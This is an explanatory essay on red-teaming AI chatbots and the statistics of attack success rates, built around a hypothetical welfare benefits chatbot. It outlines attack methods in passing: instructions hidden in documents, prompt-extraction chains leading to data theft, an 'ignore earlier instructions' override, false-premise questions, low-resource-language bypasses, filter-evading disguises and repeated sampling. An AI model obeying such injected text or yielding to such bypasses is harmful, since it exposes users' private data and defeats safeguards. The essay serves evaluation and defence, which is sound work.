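Suppose the welfare agency hires a red team before it launches its housing benefit chatbot. The team begins with a threat model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, by Microsoft's red team, recommends starting from the possible damage and working backwards to its causes. The team then notes who could cause the damage, intentionally or not, what steps that person would take and which weakness would let those steps succeed. For the agency, the damage might be that a parent never claims money she is entitled to, and the cause might be a misread rule, a badly worded question or a document that a contractor has altered. The testers will probably never try a cause that the agency overlooks at this stage.

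The wording of testers' instructions also affects what they find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods. The instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words, and some never stated what would count as harm. The researchers then adapted the instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions, gave them to the same language model acting as an attacker, and ran 22,500 attacks on five models. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the risk both led to more successful attacks than moderately specific ones. Including examples tended to increase the number of successful attacks, and explicitly defining harm reduced it. People might react differently to the same wording than a language model does. Still, two teams could test the same chatbot for the same harm and get different results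 because of their instructions, and a reader who saw only the results would not know why.

The agency must also choose its testers, and it will miss flaws that only the people it leaves out would recognise. A benefits caseworker would notice that the chatbot had applied last year's income limit, which a security specialist would probably miss. The specialist might notice that the search tool obeys instructions hidden in a document, a flaw most caseworkers would not think to look for.

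What a red-team exercise shows also depends on the testers' access. Testers who have only the public chat window are in the same position as a fraudster at home. If the agency also gives them the chatbot's hidden instructions and a copy with the filter switched off, they can work faster and see which part failed, but some of the flaws they find may be out of a real fraudster's reach. Extra access therefore makes a successful attack weaker evidence about what ordinary attackers can do, but it makes a failed search stronger evidence, because a team that found nothing with the filter off would have been unlikely to do better with it on.

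The team also needs time. In the six early exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed in 2024, members of the public and paid crowdworkers had about 30 to 50 minutes for each task, while two of the developers tested for six or seven months before release. An afternoon is enough to find out whether the chatbot gives bad advice to someone who asks a simple question rudely, but not to learn how the filter, the search tool and the model interact, and some of the worst flaws come from such combinations. In one Microsoft operation, testers got a system to reveal the names of its internal functions, hid instructions in material the system would read, and then used the resulting program to extract private data.

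Microsoft's red team found that basic techniques often work as well as methods that calculate an attack from a model's internal parameters, and sometimes better. Real attackers also mostly use basic techniques. A team with a small budget can therefore do useful work if it knows the system and the people who will use it.

### Judging, reporting and repairing

Judges then decide which of the chatbot's answers are failures. In the public contest at DEF CON in 2023, one task was to get a model to state that some people are less valuable than others. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* describes a participant who got a model to say that doctors have more value than other professions. The expert judges disagreed about whether this counted, as some thought the model had only described a profession's value to society.

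Such disagreements affect much of the field. In their 2024 review, Feffer and colleagues separated risks that people define differently, such as hate speech, from risks that almost everyone would call a failure, such as leaking private data. Of the 104 research papers they surveyed, 69 dealt only with the contested risks and 19 only with the agreed ones. The agency has less of this problem, since a caseworker can usually check a benefit rule. But reasonable caseworkers could still disagree about whether a correct but very discouraging answer is a failure.

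Judges also have to allow for chance, because a model can answer the same question well once and badly the next time. In an exercise run by Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, in January 2026, identical prompts extracted protected data on some attempts but not others (IMDA, *Challenge Report*, 2026). Partly for this reason, McGregor (2024) argues in *To Err is AI* that the computer-security term "vulnerability" does not always suit systems that work by probability. One bad answer does not show how often the fault occurs, why it occurs or which other prompts would trigger it. When Microsoft's team checked an image generator for gender stereotypes, it sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand.

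When the red team writes its report, the agency decides what others can learn from the exercise. Besides the successful attacks, readers need to know which version the team tested, what access it had, how long it spent, and which harms it deliberately did not test. Companies have often withheld such details. None of the six exercises in the 2024 review came with a full account of its costs, which makes it hard for an outside organisation to work out whether it could afford a similar one. Developers have a good reason to withhold working attacks, because criminals could use them, but that reason does not apply to the number of hours spent or the list of untested harms.

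Finally, the agency has to repair the system and test it again. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the fixes. If testers get the chatbot to reveal a claimant's address, the agency's engineers could quickly block the particular wording they used, but a slightly different request might still work. Engineers could instead remove the search tool's access to addresses, which would take longer but protect against requests nobody has thought of. Both fixes would pass a retest that only repeats the original attack. The agency needs testers who try new attacks on the repaired system, partly because a repair can introduce a fault. Majumdar and colleagues call red-teaming "performative" if the organisation does not track its findings, fix them in order of risk and check the fixes.

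### Finding a flaw and finding none

If a tester gets the chatbot to reveal an address and can do it again, the agency knows that this version has a flaw. The tester's methods, sample or motives do not matter much, because anyone can repeat the attack. If the testers find no flaw, the agency learns only that this team found none with the access and time it had. Another team may find one quickly.

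Experiments on systems with a known flaw give some idea of how often a search misses one. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes repeated attacks by language models on a computer system known to be vulnerable. Gemini Flash-Lite fully succeeded in 85% of its runs and GPT-4o-mini in 56%, so a single run of GPT-4o-mini had a 44% chance of missing at least part of the problem. These are small models attacking ordinary software, so the figures do not carry over to other red teams, most of which have no estimate of how often they miss a flaw. The agency could get a rough estimate by planting a few errors in its test system and counting how many the testers find.

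A red-team exercise that finds no harmful answers still provides some evidence, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how to calculate its strength. Suppose officials fear that the chatbot gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 100, while the supplier believes the rate is half that. The agency tries 520 independent prompts and sees no harmful answers. By Kaur's formula, this result is about 14 times more likely if the supplier is right. If the feared rate is instead 1 in 10,000, and the supplier again believes it is half that, the same result is only about 3% more likely if the supplier is right, so it provides almost no evidence for either rate. A single harmful answer would be stronger evidence, since it would be about twice as likely at the rate officials fear.

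Kaur concludes that for common harms a clean result can be stronger evidence than one observed failure. The arithmetic supports this, but in the example with a rate of 1 in 100, a single failure would also favour the supplier, because the officials expected about five. One failure still proves that the chatbot can cause the harm. That may be enough to matter if the harm is practical help with a weapon, but for a slightly wrong payment date, the rate matters.

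The same reasoning applies to skilled red teams, which do not send random prompts. A failed attack is informative only if the team would have succeeded against an unsafe system and failed against a safe one. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the system is safe rise by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of safe ones, a failure raises those odds by a factor of only 1.5. These percentages are illustrative, and measuring them for a real team would require systems whose safety is already known. But the example shows why a high rate of successful attacks does not prove that a team is good at telling safe systems from unsafe ones.

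### Experts, crowds and automated attackers

Expert teams cost the most per tester, but some dangers can't be tested without them. A hobbyist cannot tell whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work. Developers can also give experts access they would not give the public, such as a version of the model without refusals. OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns for its biological safeguards alone. But a small group with a shared background tends to look for the problems it already knows. This is worse if the testers work alongside the developers. In *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), one tester in China said that colleagues who knew how a model had been trained tended to attack it in predictable ways.

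Public exercises bring in many more kinds of people. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which argues for them, describes the main aim of red-teaming as a comprehensive view of what could go wrong with a system. The best-known attempt is the 2023 DEF CON contest. According to the summary of the organisers' report, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with eight language models over two and a half days, on 21 topics from cybersecurity to human rights. Each person had 50 minutes and submitted a conversation for grading when they thought they had succeeded. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, record 6,384 submissions, of which the judges accepted 2,702, or 42%.

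Coverage was uneven despite those numbers, because participants chose their own tasks. They tried to extract a hidden credit card number in 2,350 of the conversations, but only 275 were about false information on citizens' rights, the task closest to the work of a benefits chatbot. ITPro Today reports that judges accepted 76% of submissions on faulty arithmetic but only 20% of those meant to show a model excusing human rights violations. These percentages don't measure how often chatbots fail, because participants submitted only the attempts they thought had worked.

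A buyer also could not use the results to choose a supplier, because the organisers hid the models' names from participants and the published data did not show which company's model had produced which answer. Some companies had entered a complete system with several layers of protection, while others had entered a research model with very little safety training. Sven Cattell, who founded AI Village, one of the organisers, told CyberScoop that the agreements with the companies were "more constraining than I'd like". The White House had to persuade the companies to take part.

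The organisers wrote in AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* that isolated examples "can tell you where to look" but are not a proper evaluation. For the 2024 contest, they asked participants for documented reports on flaws, which the model's developer could accept or reject, with independent experts to settle disputes. This process is slower than tricking a chatbot, but engineers can do more with the results.

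Crowdsourced red-teaming can be cheap. In 2026 a contest with a $5,000 prize produced more than 42,000 attacks from 320 people, mainly to test how models handle African languages and settings. According to GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, 4,216 of these became part of a public benchmark. Attacks were also selected for quality and variety, so those left out did not necessarily fail. The prize fund does not show the cost of sorting through the entries. Gray Swan, a company that runs such contests, offered $171,800 in one that the UK AI Security Institute sponsored and helped to judge.

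One good reason to recruit testers widely is that a model's safeguards can hold in one language and fail in another. In the Singapore exercise, more than 80 researchers from 14 countries had three hours to extract hidden text from seven simulated applications, first in English and then in a language of their region. In one test described by IMDA (2026), testers needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to succeed in English, but a simple question in Khmer worked at once. The applications ran on two fairly small open models, so the exercise does not show that a commercial chatbot has the same weakness. By contrast, Microsoft found that refusals in one of its own small models carried over surprisingly well from English to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, but developers have far more text in those languages than in Khmer. An agency whose claimants speak several languages would have to test in each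 one.

Automated attackers are language models or other programs that write attacks, read the replies and try again. They can run overnight, repeat each attempt hundreds of times and cover many more combinations of wording and technique than people can. They also spare testers from reading disturbing material all day, a benefit discussed in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang and Suh, 2025). *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) concludes that automated methods consistently find flaws that manual or fixed tests miss, particularly in long conversations, several languages and systems that handle images or sound.

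On existing benchmarks, automated attackers find more flaws than people do, and find them faster and more cheaply. But *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out that each of these comparisons fixes the threat model in advance. The program searches well for the harms on its list, but a better search will not help if the list describes English-speaking fraudsters and the chatbot's users are mostly tired parents. The paper calls this mismatch between the people in the threat model and the people who use the system a "threat-model coverage gap".

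Automated judging has a similar limit. Microsoft's team found that a language model can reliably recognise hate speech or explicit sexual content but is less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where the team relied on human specialists. Models have improved much since then, so they can probably judge more kinds of content reliably now. The agency could find out which automated judgements to rely on by having caseworkers check a sample. Automation would then handle most of the attempts, while people would decide what to look for and settle the doubtful cases.

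### Harm without an attacker

Many of the harms that a benefits chatbot could cause involve no attack. A claimant might ask, "Since my lodger's rent means I can't get housing benefit, what else can I apply for?" If the chatbot accepts the mistaken premise and lists some food banks, it has harmed someone who asked an honest question. A red team that only tries to break through the filter would not find this failure.

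The DEF CON results support the same conclusion. Telling the chatbot to ignore its earlier instructions, a well-known trick, failed all 580 times participants tried it. Asking a question that contained a false assumption worked much better. One contestant asked about the economic effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, which it is not, and the chatbot described the country's large reserves of high-quality ore. The organisers noted that successful strategies were hard to distinguish from ordinary use, because people naturally tell a chatbot what they believe and prefer. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote the report, concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots that confirm their users' misconceptions.

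Microsoft's red team includes ordinary users in its threat models, although most research on AI safety assumes an attacker. The team has studied how chatbots respond to people who are grieving or considering self-harm, and it argues that a harmful answer is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker works to get it.

Some harms are visible only to someone who knows the place where an answer will be used. At DEF CON, Carlos Moreno, who leads an arts organisation in Tulsa, asked a model about William H. Murray, a prominent figure in Oklahoma's early history. The model praised Murray's supposed support for Native Americans and left out his role in passing racist segregation laws. A filter would not catch that answer, and a judge from another state might well see nothing wrong with it. Moreno was worried because a new state law restricted teaching about race,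 and he expected pupils to ask chatbots about what their teachers avoided.

This is the core of the sociotechnical critique of red-teaming, which holds that harm comes from how the model, its users and the institution around it interact. Majumdar and colleagues recommend starting early to catch such harms and continuing until the organisation retires the system. At the design stage, for example, a team would ask whether users might rely on the system too much and how it will show them that an answer is uncertain. The welfare agency's team might ask what happens to claimants who give up after a wrong answer, and whether the agency would ever find out.

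Experts in a subject do not necessarily know how people will use a chatbot. Ren and colleagues interviewed an engineer whose company had psychologists help design a therapy chatbot. The standard psychological questionnaires were sound, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when an AI asked the questions, and some found the questionnaires too long. The company shortened them. Attacking the model would not have revealed this problem, but watching people use the product for a few hours probably would have.

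The critique's version of red-teaming is a lot for one method to cover. If red-teaming includes every question about a product's design, users and institution, a law that requires it becomes even harder to enforce. An agency could reasonably keep the red team's task narrow and study the rest through trials with real claimants, as long as it does not present the red team's report as evidence on the questions left to the trials.

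### "The last pass"

The timing of an exercise affects what an organisation can do with its findings. Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work at technology companies, universities and government projects. Eleven said red-teaming happened after the software had been built, and four said it sometimes came just before release. The researchers describe this as treating red-teaming as "the last pass". By then, fixing a serious problem is expensive and delays the launch, so managers have a reason to hope the team finds none.

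Some managers intervened to limit the attacks. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the attackers should let the defenders win because it would save trouble later. Another tester's team was working on weather prediction software and interrupted the sensors that supplied its data. Leaders ordered the team to stop the attacks. The defenders could not repair the weakness, which lay in the system's basic design.

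Rules can also narrow what red-teamers test. A specialist who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. A chatbot can pass such a test and still give dangerous advice in polite language. One engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry because it expected regulators to go after the worst offender.

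These interviews cannot show how common such pressure is. The sample was small, participants were recruited partly through other participants' contacts, and more than half had less than a year's experience of red-teaming. All of them worked in China, where the rules on content differ from those in Europe or America. But problems found late are harder to fix in any country. A test in the final week before launch would satisfy a rule that requires only testing before release, even if the developer no longer had time to fix anything important.

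The 2024 review by Feffer and colleagues covered six exercises, most of them by American companies. All six found harmful behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. This was part of the reviewers' case for their charge of "security theater". A company could announce that it had red-teamed its model without explaining what the team had looked for or what had changed. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) agrees, and treats such announcements as a way for companies to acknowledge a concern and show that they are already dealing with it.

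Releasing the models was not necessarily wrong, since red-teaming is supposed to let developers fix flaws before release. But developers often gave few details of their fixes and had no standard way to report whether these had worked, so outsiders could not tell whether a tested model had been repaired. Feffer and colleagues also found that in every case red-teaming uncovered harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and they wanted developers to keep doing it alongside other tests.

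### Flaws that developers fixed

In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of flaws that government testers had found in their products. The testers came from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, and the UK AI Security Institute. These accounts are the best public evidence that red-teaming by outsiders can make a widely used system safer.

CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer and use websites on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found two fairly traditional flaws and at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. After further analysis, they combined the flaws with a technique for taking over an AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer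 the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

A team that had stopped after its first analysis would have reported two harmless flaws, and one with expertise in only traditional security or only AI might not have seen how to combine them. CAISI had early access to the product, but it red-teamed the version that OpenAI had already released, so testing before release had not caught the problem.

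The UK institute's work with OpenAI lasted longer. From May 2025, the institute tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to develop biological weapons. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes, models with some protections removed, and access to the reasoning of the programs that monitor conversations. The two sides met about once a week. The institute attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. It submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, which led to changes in the product, OpenAI's enforcement of its rules, and the training of its filters.

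OpenAI reports that the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger after the repairs. Near the end, the testers could still get past all the protections, but they needed sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI had switched off account bans for them, and an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before succeeding. The repairs therefore made an attack harder and riskier, but not impossible. Microsoft's team considers this the realistic goal, because it expects that someone with enough time and money can break almost any system.

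Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on the filters that protect its Claude models. The government testers found weaknesses before and after release, some of which Anthropic patched directly. In one case, the testers disguised harmful exchanges so that the filters did not recognise them, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. Anthropic also found that testers uncovered more complex flaws through repeated testing than in a single evaluation, because they came to know the system.

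The companies wrote these accounts themselves and chose which flaws to describe. NIST confirmed that the testing had led to concrete security improvements, and the UK institute also endorsed the accounts, but both referred readers to the companies for the details. Neither company published figures that would let an outsider compare its safeguards before and after the repairs. The specific fixes are still good evidence that the testing had practical value, especially a one-day repair of a flaw that could have exposed users' accounts.

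The testers had unusual advantages, including months of work, internal documents and engineers who answered their questions. The companies granted all of this voluntarily and can withhold it later. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic did not give the UK institute access to its later Mythos 5.1 model before release.

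## What conclusions do the numbers support?

A chatbot that answers 1,000 test questions without a harmful reply may still give 3,000 harmful replies in a million uses. The reported rate of successful attacks on a system can rise from 1% to 63% just because testers tried each attack 100 times instead of once. A model that beats a rival on a benchmark may be no better on other questions of the same kind. Officials can use numbers like these if they know how testers chose the questions, what they counted as one trial and how accurately they judged the answers, but published results often leave this information out.

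### "We found no failures"

Suppose the welfare agency picks 1,000 questions at random from all those that claimants ask, and the chatbot gives a harmless answer to every one. If the true rate of harmful answers is p, each answer has a 1 − p chance of being harmless, and the chance that all 1,000 are harmless is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. With p at 1%, this result would occur in about one test in 23,000, so the agency can dismiss that possibility. But the agency could not rule out a rate of 0.01%, because the same result would then occur in nine tests out of ten.

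By convention, statisticians draw the line at the rate that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small rates, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. With 1,000 clean trials, the upper bound is 0.3%, or 3,000 harmful answers in a million uses. This is the highest rate that the test does not rule out, not a best guess, and the true rate could be zero.

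Kaur traces this bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to current safety benchmarks. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a test with no harmful outputs is still consistent with a harmful-output rate of up to 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, which lowers the bound to 0.14%. Developers could publish these bounds without further testing, and readers would learn more from "below 0.57%" than from "no harmful outputs".

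Kaur also calculates how often a flawed system would pass with no failures at all:

| True rate of harmful answers | Chance of a clean run in 520 trials | In 2,100 trials | In 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

These figures assume that the trials are independent and that testers drew them at random from real use. Benchmarks seldom meet either condition. Designers often reword a few templates many times, and a chatbot that handles one question about a lodger's rent will probably handle nine rewordings of it. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts from each template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation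 of 0.1, 1,000 prompts are equivalent to about 526 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.3% to roughly 0.57%.

Even the number of trials can be unclear. Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model stated that 4 of 328 test prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. The report therefore lacks the rate of harm per response, which is the rate that matters to users.

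Random sampling from real use is the harder condition to meet. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 questions that people had put to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real questions. A clean benchmark result therefore puts no limit on the failure rate in use, unless there is some reason to think the model behaves alike on both kinds of prompt. The comparison covers only ordinary users' questions, and the benchmarks may be closer to what attackers write. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would settle this.

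Even if the agency samples ordinary claimants' questions perfectly, an adversary's questions will not resemble the sample. Suppose 1 question in 100,000 makes the chatbot reveal another claimant's address. A random sample of 1,000 questions will miss it 99% of the time. A fraudster searches for the question that works, uses it again and perhaps sells it. Almost all of the fraudster's later questions then succeed, even though the agency's 0.3% bound was correct for ordinary claimants.

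A red team that adapts to the chatbot's replies searches for weaknesses the way the fraudster does, but its prompts are no longer independent. Kaur argues that an expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. One failed campaign therefore rules out very little, because the upper bound with n = 1 is 95%. Five failed campaigns of 100 prompts, each started from scratch by a different tester, would lower the bound to 45%. If the agency counted all 500 prompts as separate trials, it would calculate a bound of 0.6% and greatly overstate what it knew.

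### "System A is safer than system B"

Suppose two suppliers bid for the agency's contract, one reporting an attack success rate of 5% and the other 20%. This rate is the share of attempted attacks that a judge counts as producing the unwanted behaviour. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat it as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as a poll estimates a country's views. Comparing two rates makes sense only if the underlying probabilities are comparable and each rate is an accurate estimate. They call these conditions conceptual coherence and measurement validity, respectively.

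They define the underlying probability through a "probabilistic threat model" with three parts. The success criteria, s, determine whether a given answer counts as the unwanted behaviour. The goal distribution, D, describes what attackers want and how often they want it. The conditions, C, cover the attackers' access, information and resources. For the agency, s might be "the answer contains another claimant's address", D might be the requests that fraudsters and abusive former partners would make, and C might be an hour with the public chat window. If an attacker makes one attempt at each goal, the underlying probability is:

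α = the probability that s = 1, for a goal drawn from D and an attack made under C

Testers cannot observe α directly. They write a list of n goals, run the attack on each, and have a judge, J, mark each answer 1 for success or 0 for failure:

attack success rate = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n

The list substitutes for D and the judge for s, and either can be a poor substitute. The name is also slightly misleading, because researchers usually measure the share of goals that an attacker achieved, however many attempts each one took.

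#### One attempt or many

The number of attempts can greatly change the result. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. Two suppliers could sell the agency identical chatbots and report attack success rates of 1% and 63%, because one tried each attack once and the other tried it 100 times. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to judging a new drug by its patients' survival after two years and the old drug by survival after three.

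Researchers have made the mistake of comparing success rates for attacks that were given different numbers of attempts. In 2023 Huang and colleagues reported that their attack on Meta's Llama 2 succeeded for 89% of harmful requests, against 31% for a leading rival attack. Their method varied the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, and collected 392 answers to each request. It counted as a success if a scoring program's top-ranked answer was harmful. The rival attack got one answer per request. If each answer independently had a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 answers would include at least one harmful answer 98% of the time.

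Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same 100 requests, sampling 49 answers to each request at each of 49 settings. The success rate for single attempts stayed near 20% at almost every setting. But when they counted a request as a success if any of its 49 answers was harmful, the rate rose as the settings became more random. Randomness made some requests less likely to succeed, but it also gave many requests that had almost no chance of success a small chance on each attempt, so they were more likely to succeed at least once in 49 attempts.

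In one study, researchers sent Llama 2 160 harmful requests, 50 times each, without using any attack technique but with the model set to give highly varied answers. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was harmful. An earlier comparison of 17 attack methods had reported 88% for the best method on the same model and less than 60% for most of the others, so simple repetition did about as well as the best attack method. The two studies used different judges, so the small gap between 83% and 88% is not meaningful. Llama 2 is old, but repeating a request gives any model whose answers vary more chances to produce a harmful one.

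The agency could not fix the problem by converting one supplier's rate with the formula, because the formula works only if every goal has the same chance of success. Two chatbots tested on the same 100 goals could both fail in 1% of single attempts. If one has a 1% chance of failing on each goal, an attacker who tries each goal 100 times will achieve about 63 of them. If the other always fails on one goal and never on the rest, the same attacker will achieve only one.

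Real systems also differ in this way, and their ranking can change with the number of attempts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five fairly small open models on 313 harmful requests. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. It looked no worse than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples, but worse after 1,000. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attack methods on GPT-4.1-mini and found that the one that did worse at the first attempt was ahead by the fifteenth.

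Feng and colleagues also predict the rate for many attempts from a smaller test. They make several attempts at each goal, estimate how the chance of success varies between goals, and assume that this variation follows a standard curve called a Beta distribution. The share of goals not yet achieved then shrinks as a power of the number of attempts. For example, if 40% of goals remain after 100 attempts and the estimated power is 0.4, about 16% will remain after 1,000. In their experiments, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The prediction assumes that attempts are independent, so it would not cover an attacker who learns from each refusal.

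The right number of attempts depends on the threat model. The rate after five attempts is a sensible measure if the agency's chatbot locks users out after five suspicious requests and fraudsters can't easily open new accounts. If anyone can run a script against the chat window all night, the rate after one attempt is nearly useless.

#### Judges and requests

A judge's mistakes can also make two equally safe systems look different. A judge may miss some successful attacks and may count some harmless answers as successes. On average:

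measured rate = (share of real successes that the judge detects × α) + (share of harmless answers that the judge wrongly flags × (1 − α))

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on both systems succeed half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This would happen if the judge detected 76% of real successes and wrongly flagged 16% of harmless answers on the first system, but the figures were 90% and 30% on the second. A supplier that states only the judge's overall accuracy has therefore not shown that the comparison is fair.

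Harmless responses wrongly flagged as harmful matter most when a system is safe. If the agency's chatbot never revealed an address but the judge misclassified 2% of its refusals as disclosures, the measured disclosure rate would be 2%. Two automated judges often misclassified one kind of harmless response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models. The choice of judge can also determine whether an attack appears to work. One method had a success rate of zero against every model under a judge that looked for certain phrases, but up to 43% against OpenAI's GPT models under a more careful judge.

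The list of requests can be just as misleading. The comparison of 17 attack methods used 160 requests that were supposed to break AI companies' rules, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. It reported attack success rates above 80% for political requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political requests and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of them. Seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A model that correctly answered those two would have looked less safe than one that refused.

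The agency would also need far more trials to compare two systems than to set an upper bound for one. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,700 prompts per system for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is only about 23%. A test of that size would usually fail to detect that a supplier had halved its harm rate, and a supplier could often report "no significant difference" even if its rate had doubled.

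### "The model scores 90%"

Suppose the chatbot correctly answers 450 of the agency's 500 benchmark questions, or 90%. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two meanings of that figure. Benchmark accuracy is the model's accuracy on those 500 questions. Generalised accuracy is the accuracy it would have on all similar questions, of which the 500 are a sample.

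If the chatbot always gives the same answer to the same question, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 90%. Its generalised accuracy is uncertain, because another 500 questions would have produced a somewhat different score. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or about 1.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 87.4% to 92.6%. If the agency required 90% accuracy, the chatbot would meet the requirement on the benchmark, but the agency could not be confident that it would do so on claimants' other questions.

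The same difference affects comparisons. Suppose a second chatbot, also perfectly consistent, gets 435 of the 500 questions right, or 87%. The first is certainly better on this benchmark. But if the first was right on 45 questions the second got wrong, and the second was right on 30 the first got wrong, the 95% interval for the first chatbot's lead on the wider set of similar questions runs from about −0.4 to +6.4 percentage points. The second could be slightly better on that wider set, and the agency might reasonably choose it if it were cheaper.

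Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, some pairs of models may differ significantly on GPQA-Diamond in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. The usual formula, which divides the spread of the scores by the square root of the number of questions, gave intervals that were too wide for benchmark accuracy. It was valid for generalised accuracy, but testers could get a more precise estimate by asking each question several times. Repetition reduces only the uncertainty that comes from a model's inconsistency, so an agency that asks 500 questions ten times each still has the uncertainty that comes from using only 500 questions.

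NIST's statisticians also tried generalised linear mixed models, which are standard in other fields and estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. These gave similar scores with narrower intervals. The method requires extra assumptions about how difficulty varies, some of which testers can check against the data. Testers can also use it to find problems in the benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, for example, the question-writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

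Equal scores can come from different kinds of failure. The models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading simple tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the tables, they did better on some questions than on others, but were more consistent when asked the same question again. On the arguments, they were more likely to answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. If the benefits chatbot failed in the first way, it might always give the wrong answer to people with lodgers, and the agency could send their questions to a caseworker. If it failed in the second way, any claimant could get a wrong answer, and the agency would have to check answers to every kind of question.

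Generalised accuracy applies only to questions like those in the benchmark. If the agency took its 500 questions from caseworkers' files, the sample would leave out questions from people who gave up before reaching a caseworker. A narrow interval also does not establish construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Nor does a score of 90% show how serious the errors are. The score would be the same whether the 50 errors were wrong payment dates or parents wrongly told not to apply.

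### Failures too rare to sample

By the 3/n rule, ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. Rates this low matter for popular products. Angell and colleagues point out that if a model receives a million queries a day and each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, it would produce about one harmful answer a day. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to run much larger tests or to predict rare failures from small tests.

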